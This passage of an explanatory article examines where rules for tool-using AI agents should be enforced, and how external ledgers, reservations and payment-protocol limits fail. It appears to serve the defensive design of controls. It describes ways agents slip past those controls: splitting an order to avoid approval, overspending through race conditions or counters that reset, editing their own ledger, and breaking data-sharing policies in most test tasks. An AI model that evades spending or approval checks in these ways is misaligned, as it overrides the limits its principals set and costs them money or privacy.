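Four questions decide where a rule belongs.

- **Can software determine the state from receipts?** If it can't, an external record will contain somebody's interpretation, and a gate will enforce that interpretation.
- **Can someone reverse a breach?** If so, it may be enough to detect it afterwards. If not, the check has to come before the action.
- **Must the rule hold across sessions or agents?** Then the record has to be outside any one context, however good the model is.
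- **Does anyone need a guarantee?** Then software must be able to refuse, since displaying a record leaves the decision to the model.

The table applies the questions to common rules. The answers describe typical cases, and a particular company's may differ.

| Rule | State from receipts? | Reversible? | Across sessions or agents? | Guarantee needed? | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
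| spending cap | yes | sometimes, by refund | often | usually | external total, and software refuses orders above the cap |
| contact limit | yes, if each recipient has one identity | no | often | sometimes | external count per recipient, with refusal |
| exactly-once action | yes | sometimes | often | for payments | external record that blocks repeats, with an alert if the action is missing |
| freeze or approval | yes, if notices and approvals arrive as structured data | depends on the action | yes | usually | external table of current freezes and approvers, with refusal |
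| revoked permission | yes, from the permission system | not once the agent has read the data | yes | yes | permission system, which software consults before every action |
| role separation | yes | sometimes, by a second review | yes | usually | external log of who did what, with refusal |
| cumulative disclosure of private data | only for exact fields, not paraphrases | no | yes | often | external list of fields sent to each recipient, with refusal, and human review of free text |
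| duty with a deadline | usually | no | often | refusal can't give one | external timer that alerts someone or performs the action |
| rule that needs judgement | no | varies | varies | software can't give one | model or human reviewer, with hard limits on the worst outcomes |

An exactly-once action must happen at most once and at least once. The first requirement is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it by blocking repeats, but the gate can't make the agent act in the first place. If the agent has to pay an invoice exactly once, the software should block a second payment and notify someone if the first is still missing near the due date.

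Role separation means that the same person or agent must not do certain tasks together, such as requesting an order and approving it. Software can enforce this with a set of past events as long as the roles don't change hands. If Ana and Ben swap roles, it also needs to know who currently holds each role. Tracking these swaps is the only case in the table where the TC0 bound applies to the model, but software can store the current roles in five rows.

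Cumulative disclosure is the hardest case. A postcode, a birth date and a job title may each be harmless, but together they can identify a person. Software can record which of these fields each recipient has received and refuse to send the third, but it can't reliably recognize that "she turned forty last week" reveals a birth date. ContrAgent's checks match exact values, so they similarly can't track information that the model has rewritten. Companies that need a guarantee have to use a blunter rule, such as blocking all outside messages once the agent has opened a customer's file.

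Many small limits can be left to the model to enforce. If a user asks for at most five web searches in a session, and a sixth would cost a fraction of a cent, building a gate to block it is hardly worth the effort. Showing the model a running count is usually enough.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Better models weaken part of the case for keeping constraints outside the model. Some already track long histories by reasoning. In the procurement test by Zhang and colleagues, written reasoning closed much of the gap between a transcript and an enforcement gate. Training can also help. When Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with their compliance score as a reward, its accuracy on unseen procedures rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. If a rule covers only one session and mistakes are easy to fix, a developer may reasonably drop the external record as models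 improve.

Even an improved model can't count spending that isn't in its context. A better model could, and probably would, look up the balance with a tool, but the balance would then be stored outside the model.

A low error rate is also hard to demonstrate, because doing so takes a very long test without errors, and a new model version or a different prompt could require another. Code that adds an amount to a total and compares the total with 500 takes only a few lines, which a colleague can check in minutes. Both the code and the model depend equally on correct receipts.

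A spending cap should be enforced outside the model. A customer who lies to the agent, or an attacker who writes to it, is trying to change its goal, and better arithmetic doesn't prevent that. Companies limit even trusted employees' payment cards, partly because someone else might get hold of the card. The cap should also hold if the developer replaces the model with a cheaper one.

Better models make gates less of a burden, because an agent that rarely attempts a forbidden action is rarely blocked. ContrAgent's check adds about 0.16 milliseconds per call in the prompt-injection test, so removing it would save little time. Better models could make the most difference with rules that need judgement, since software can't determine whether an agent has kept them.

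## How can an external record still fail?

Software adds up receipts correctly, but an agent can exceed its budget if the software checks the total too late, leaves out some payments or lets the agent change the record. Most of these faults have known remedies, but the payment protocols now available to agents apply only some of them. Several protocols limit each payment without keeping a total across payments.

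### Two agents and one balance

Suppose the purchasing agent asks one sub-agent to buy a lamp and another to buy a keyboard. The shared record correctly shows that 420 of the 500 dollars have been spent. Each sub-agent finds its item for 60 dollars.

| Step | Lamp agent | Keyboard agent | Recorded total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads 420 | | 420 |
| 2 | | reads 420 | 420 |
| 3 | works out 480 and buys | | 420 |
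| 4 | | works out 480 and buys | 420 |
| 5 | receipt arrives | | 480 |
| 6 | | receipt arrives | 540 |

Both agents did the arithmetic correctly, and each would have obeyed the limit if the total it read had included the other's purchase. A gate that reads the total before each order would not have helped, because it would also have read 420 twice. If *m* agents each place an order for *a* dollars at the same moment, and each order alone is within the limit, together they can exceed it by up to (*m* − 1) × *a* dollars. Ten agents with 60-dollar orders could overspend by up to 540 dollars.

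A check made only after spending is worse, because it can't keep the total under 500 dollars. If the total is 480 after the first receipt, work continues, and everything stops only after the next receipt brings the total to 540. Even a single agent can exceed the limit by placing a 200-dollar order when the total is 420. The check does prevent further spending, which is useful when an agent repeats a cheap request thousands of times.

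The remedy is to reserve the money before the purchase and settle the account afterwards. The software keeps two numbers, the amount spent *S* and the amount reserved *R*. It grants a reservation of *a* dollars only if

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ 500

and then adds *a* to *R*. The comparison and the addition have to be atomic, which means that no other request can come between them.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Result |
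| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 420 | 0 | |
| lamp agent requests 60 | 420 | 60 | granted |
| keyboard agent requests 60 | 420 | 60 | refused, since the total could reach 540 |
| lamp receipt arrives for 57 | 477 | 0 | settled, and 3 dollars return to the budget |
| keyboard agent requests 23 for a cheaper model | 477 | 23 | granted |

If a purchase fails, the software releases its reservation. The sum *S* + *R* cannot exceed 500 as long as no purchase costs more than its reservation. Each reservation therefore has to cover the highest possible price, including tax and delivery.

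A sub-agent may also crash after placing an order but before the receipt arrives. If its reservation never expires, the money stays locked. If the reservation expires after ten minutes but the shop accepted the order, another agent can spend the same money. The software should therefore check with the shop whether the order went through before releasing the money. All payments must also go through the software, because a sub-agent that has the card number can buy without a reservation.

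### Approvals that no longer hold

Permissions can also change between the check and the purchase. Ana may approve a hardware order at 10:00 and swap roles with Ben at 10:02, before the software sends the order at 10:05. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a system called BSC-R that addresses this gap. When software approves an action, BSC-R issues a single-use authorization that covers only that exact action and records the facts that justified it, such as the current policy and the approver's authority. Just before the action takes effect, BSC-R rechecks those facts and blocks the action if a relevant one has changed.

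The test used 10,302 tool calls from a benchmark in which attackers try to manipulate agents. After the calls were approved, a separate program changed the circumstances so that 4,403 of them were no longer valid.

| What the software checks | Invalid actions that went through |
| --- | --- |
| everything, but only at approval | 100% |
| only the exact action, again at the end | 60.5% |
| only authority and related facts, again at the end | 39.0% |
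| both, again at the end | 0% |

All four versions let every valid action through. The early check was bound to fail because every change came after it. The perfect score in the last row is limited evidence, because the program changed the kinds of facts that BSC-R records. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks by other researchers, BSC-R let invalid actions through in 25 percent of cases. These mostly involved facts that it doesn't record, such as where a piece of data came from.

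Recording too much causes the opposite problem. An earlier version of BSC-R required an authorization to keep the same internal identifier, so it blocked valid actions when another program regenerated the identifier without changing anyone's authority. A budget check could fail in the same way if approval for a 60-dollar order required the total to remain exactly 420 dollars. Another agent's 5-dollar purchase would then cancel the approval, even though the order would still fit the budget.

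### Retries

Suppose the agent orders a chair for 160 dollars and the connection drops before the shop replies. The agent doesn't know whether the order went through, so it tries again. If the software counts every request, it may record 320 dollars for a single chair. If it counts only the confirmations it receives, it may record 160 dollars when the shop has sold two chairs.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one purchase. For each key, the shop completes only one purchase and the ledger has only one entry. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that this can fail with agents because the model rewrites the request for each attempt. The new text may differ slightly, which would change a key computed from it. Software can avoid this by creating the key when it reserves the money, storing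 the request, and resending it unchanged.

A payment company can also detect the mismatch. Checkout.com's reference for the *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a standard for purchases through AI agents, includes an error for a key reused with a different request. This stops a reworded order that keeps its old key, but not one with a new key.

### Would restoring the agent fix the mistake?

Some software saves an agent's state at intervals so that a developer can restore it to an earlier point. Restoring the agent doesn't undo its purchases, and Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent may repeat payments that have already gone through. The developer should not restore the ledger along with the agent. If the agent has spent 500 dollars and the developer restores both to a point when it had spent 340, the ledger will omit 160 dollars that the shop has already received.

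The researchers examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find out how often restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. It would have been enough in 35 runs (37 percent). In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have started with the same fault. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

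Something also has to notice the error before anyone can restore the agent. In 68 runs, evidence of the error appeared in the agent's messages or observations before the run failed, but the agent acted on it in only 7. Agents or software responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. For example, an agent caught in a loop would choose a different next action but keep the false belief that had caused the loop.

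The language model Claude did the annotation, and no one has measured how well it agrees with human annotators. The researchers also didn't rerun the agents from a restored state, so the count of 35 runs is a judgement based on the logs. The tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, and none of the runs changed a shared or third-party system. Restoring the state would probably work less often for agents that spend money, because some of their mistakes would have irreversible consequences.

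### Split purchases and counters that reset

Software can also keep an exact count of the wrong thing. If a manager has to approve any order above 100 dollars, an agent can still buy a 240-dollar set of shelves without approval by placing three 80-dollar orders. It may do this without meaning to evade the rule, since a smaller order is a natural thing to try after the software refuses a large one. The remedy is to limit total spending over a period as well as the size of each order.

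A limit for each supplier has a similar weakness. If the limit is 200 dollars and there are five suppliers, the agent can spend 1,000 dollars, and each new supplier adds another 200. The payment company Dakota lets customers set such limits, but it requires a cap on the total amount or number of payments across all payees before they can add a payee to an existing authorization.

ContrAgent's counters restart in each session. If a spending counter did the same, an agent with a 500-dollar limit could spend 1,500 dollars in three sessions unless the software carried the total over. A monthly limit also resets, so the agent could spend 500 dollars on 31 January and another 500 on 1 February. To prevent this, the software can add up spending over the last 30 days instead of the calendar month.

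Changing the period can also hide earlier spending. Suppose an agent spends 450 dollars on the 2nd of the month, and on the 20th someone changes the monthly limit to a weekly one. The current week then shows no spending. Dakota doesn't allow this change because it would regroup all past payments. The customer has to cancel the authorization and create a new one, which should prompt someone to ask whether earlier spending still counts.

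### A record that the agent can edit

If the ledger is in the agent's working folder, an agent that can edit files can change its own balance. It could do this by accident, for example by deleting old files or "correcting" a total that doesn't match its notes. The agent should be able to read the ledger but not write to it. A separate program should make the entries from receipts sent directly by the shop, and correct mistakes by adding new entries so that the old ones remain visible.

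Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes a small software project that refuses any payment that would take a task's total spending above the cap. The user withdraws a permission by adding a signed entry to a log, and an entry signed with the wrong key has no effect. However, the spending ledger is a file, so a developer still has to make sure the agent can't write to it.

### When the record lacks the deciding fact

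In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) studied cases in which neither the request nor the tool results show that an action is forbidden. In one, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files contains pay guidance that only managers and HR may see, but neither its name nor the folder listing shows this. Better tracking wouldn't help because the agent never had the information.

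Five models each received 60 such tasks, and each broke a policy in 54 to 59 of them. The models had instructions to get things done without unnecessary questions, which probably increased the number of violations. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95 to 41 percent of tasks. The models still lacked information about which files or people the rules applied to.

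Wu and Gong then tested Sentinel, an enforcement layer with a record of people, documents and their restrictions. It works out what each proposed action would change and checks the result against a set of rules, some of which take earlier actions into account. For example, Sentinel keeps a list of the documents an agent has read, so if the agent reads a confidential financial report and later writes a summary for an outside partner, Sentinel blocks the message.

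On the 60 risky tasks and 60 safe ones, Sentinel judged 92.99 percent of the runs correctly, compared with 68.83 percent for a simple filter that saw only the visible content. It wrongly flagged five safe runs and missed 37 of 304 violations. Ten of those misses were less serious because Sentinel asked the user for clarification instead of allowing the action.

Sentinel had a complete record in this test, but few companies have one. In a separate experiment, Wu and Gong randomly removed people and documents from the record.

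| Share of entries left in the record | Violations detected, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 0% | 20% |

Some gaps matter more than others. Removing one outside contact who appeared in many cases lowered detection by 23 percent. Sentinel never blocked a safe action in this experiment, however incomplete the record was, so a developer relying on user complaints about wrongly blocked actions would not learn that entries were missing.

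A budget record can be incomplete in the same way. If a colleague uses a company card to buy a desk out of the 500 dollars, the spending total in the agent's ledger is too low until someone enters the purchase. The record can also contain errors, as when the matcher in the procurement test assigned a phrase to the wrong step.

### Do payment protocols keep a running total?

A developer might rely on the payment method's own limits instead of building a ledger. Some of these limits apply to each payment and others to the total.

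In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that sets conditions for the agent's purchases. These can include a limit on each payment and a limit on the total. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the first an "amount range" and the second a "budget". A payment is within the budget only if it and all earlier payments under the mandate add up to no more than the maximum. A mandate that allows repeated payments but sets only an amount range therefore doesn't limit the total.

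AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the checks to the credential provider (the company that supplies the payment details) and to the payment network if one is involved. They must use ordinary code rather than a language model, and to check a budget they must keep a running total. That total covers only one mandate, so a user who signs two mandates with budgets of 500 dollars each has authorized 1,000 dollars.

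The rule also requires the provider to add each amount to the total after approving it, but it doesn't require the check and the addition to be a single operation. A provider that does them separately could approve both the lamp and the keyboard before adding either amount to the total.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* addresses a related threat, in which a manipulated agent uses one mandate for several purchases at once. It forbids the agent's language model from signing overlapping purchases, whereas payment companies "may" reject them. The model that the attacker has manipulated must therefore enforce this rule on itself. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each purchase before signing it with the agent's key.

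An external record can also fail if its units are unclear. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount range in cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A company that read a limit of 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow a hundred times the intended spending.

A product may also fail to enforce a cap that the specification defines. FARIGATE, a gate that checks AP2 mandates, records the budget condition as evidence but doesn't enforce it yet.

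The Agentic Commerce Protocol limits each payment separately. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry date, issued by the merchant's payment company. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* shows a token also restricted to one merchant and one checkout. These limits reduce the damage from a stolen token, but six tokens for 100 dollars each still allow someone to spend 600 dollars.

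Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists the amount already charged next to the maximum, so Stripe keeps a total for each token. But each token is for one seller, so an agent that buys from several sellers needs several tokens, each with its own limit.

Dakota comes closest to an ordinary budget. It keeps totals for each period, for each payee and for all payees together, and refuses any payment that would push a total over its cap. It checks a scheduled payment only on the due date, so an agent that schedules too much may not find out until days later, when a supplier has gone unpaid. Dakota therefore advises developers to look up the remaining amount before scheduling a payment.

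| System | Limit on each payment | Cumulative cap | Who keeps the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 | yes, if the mandate has an amount range | yes, if the mandate has a budget | credential provider, and the network if involved, for each mandate |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | yes | no | nobody across tokens |
| Stripe shared payment tokens | yes | only within one token | Stripe, for each token |
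| Dakota | yes | yes, per payee or for all payees, in each period | Dakota |

None of these totals includes purchases made through another payment system. If the purchasing agent can use more than one system, enforcing the 500-dollar limit requires a single ledger that every purchase must go through, and the ledger must reserve the amount before the agent receives any token or signs any purchase.
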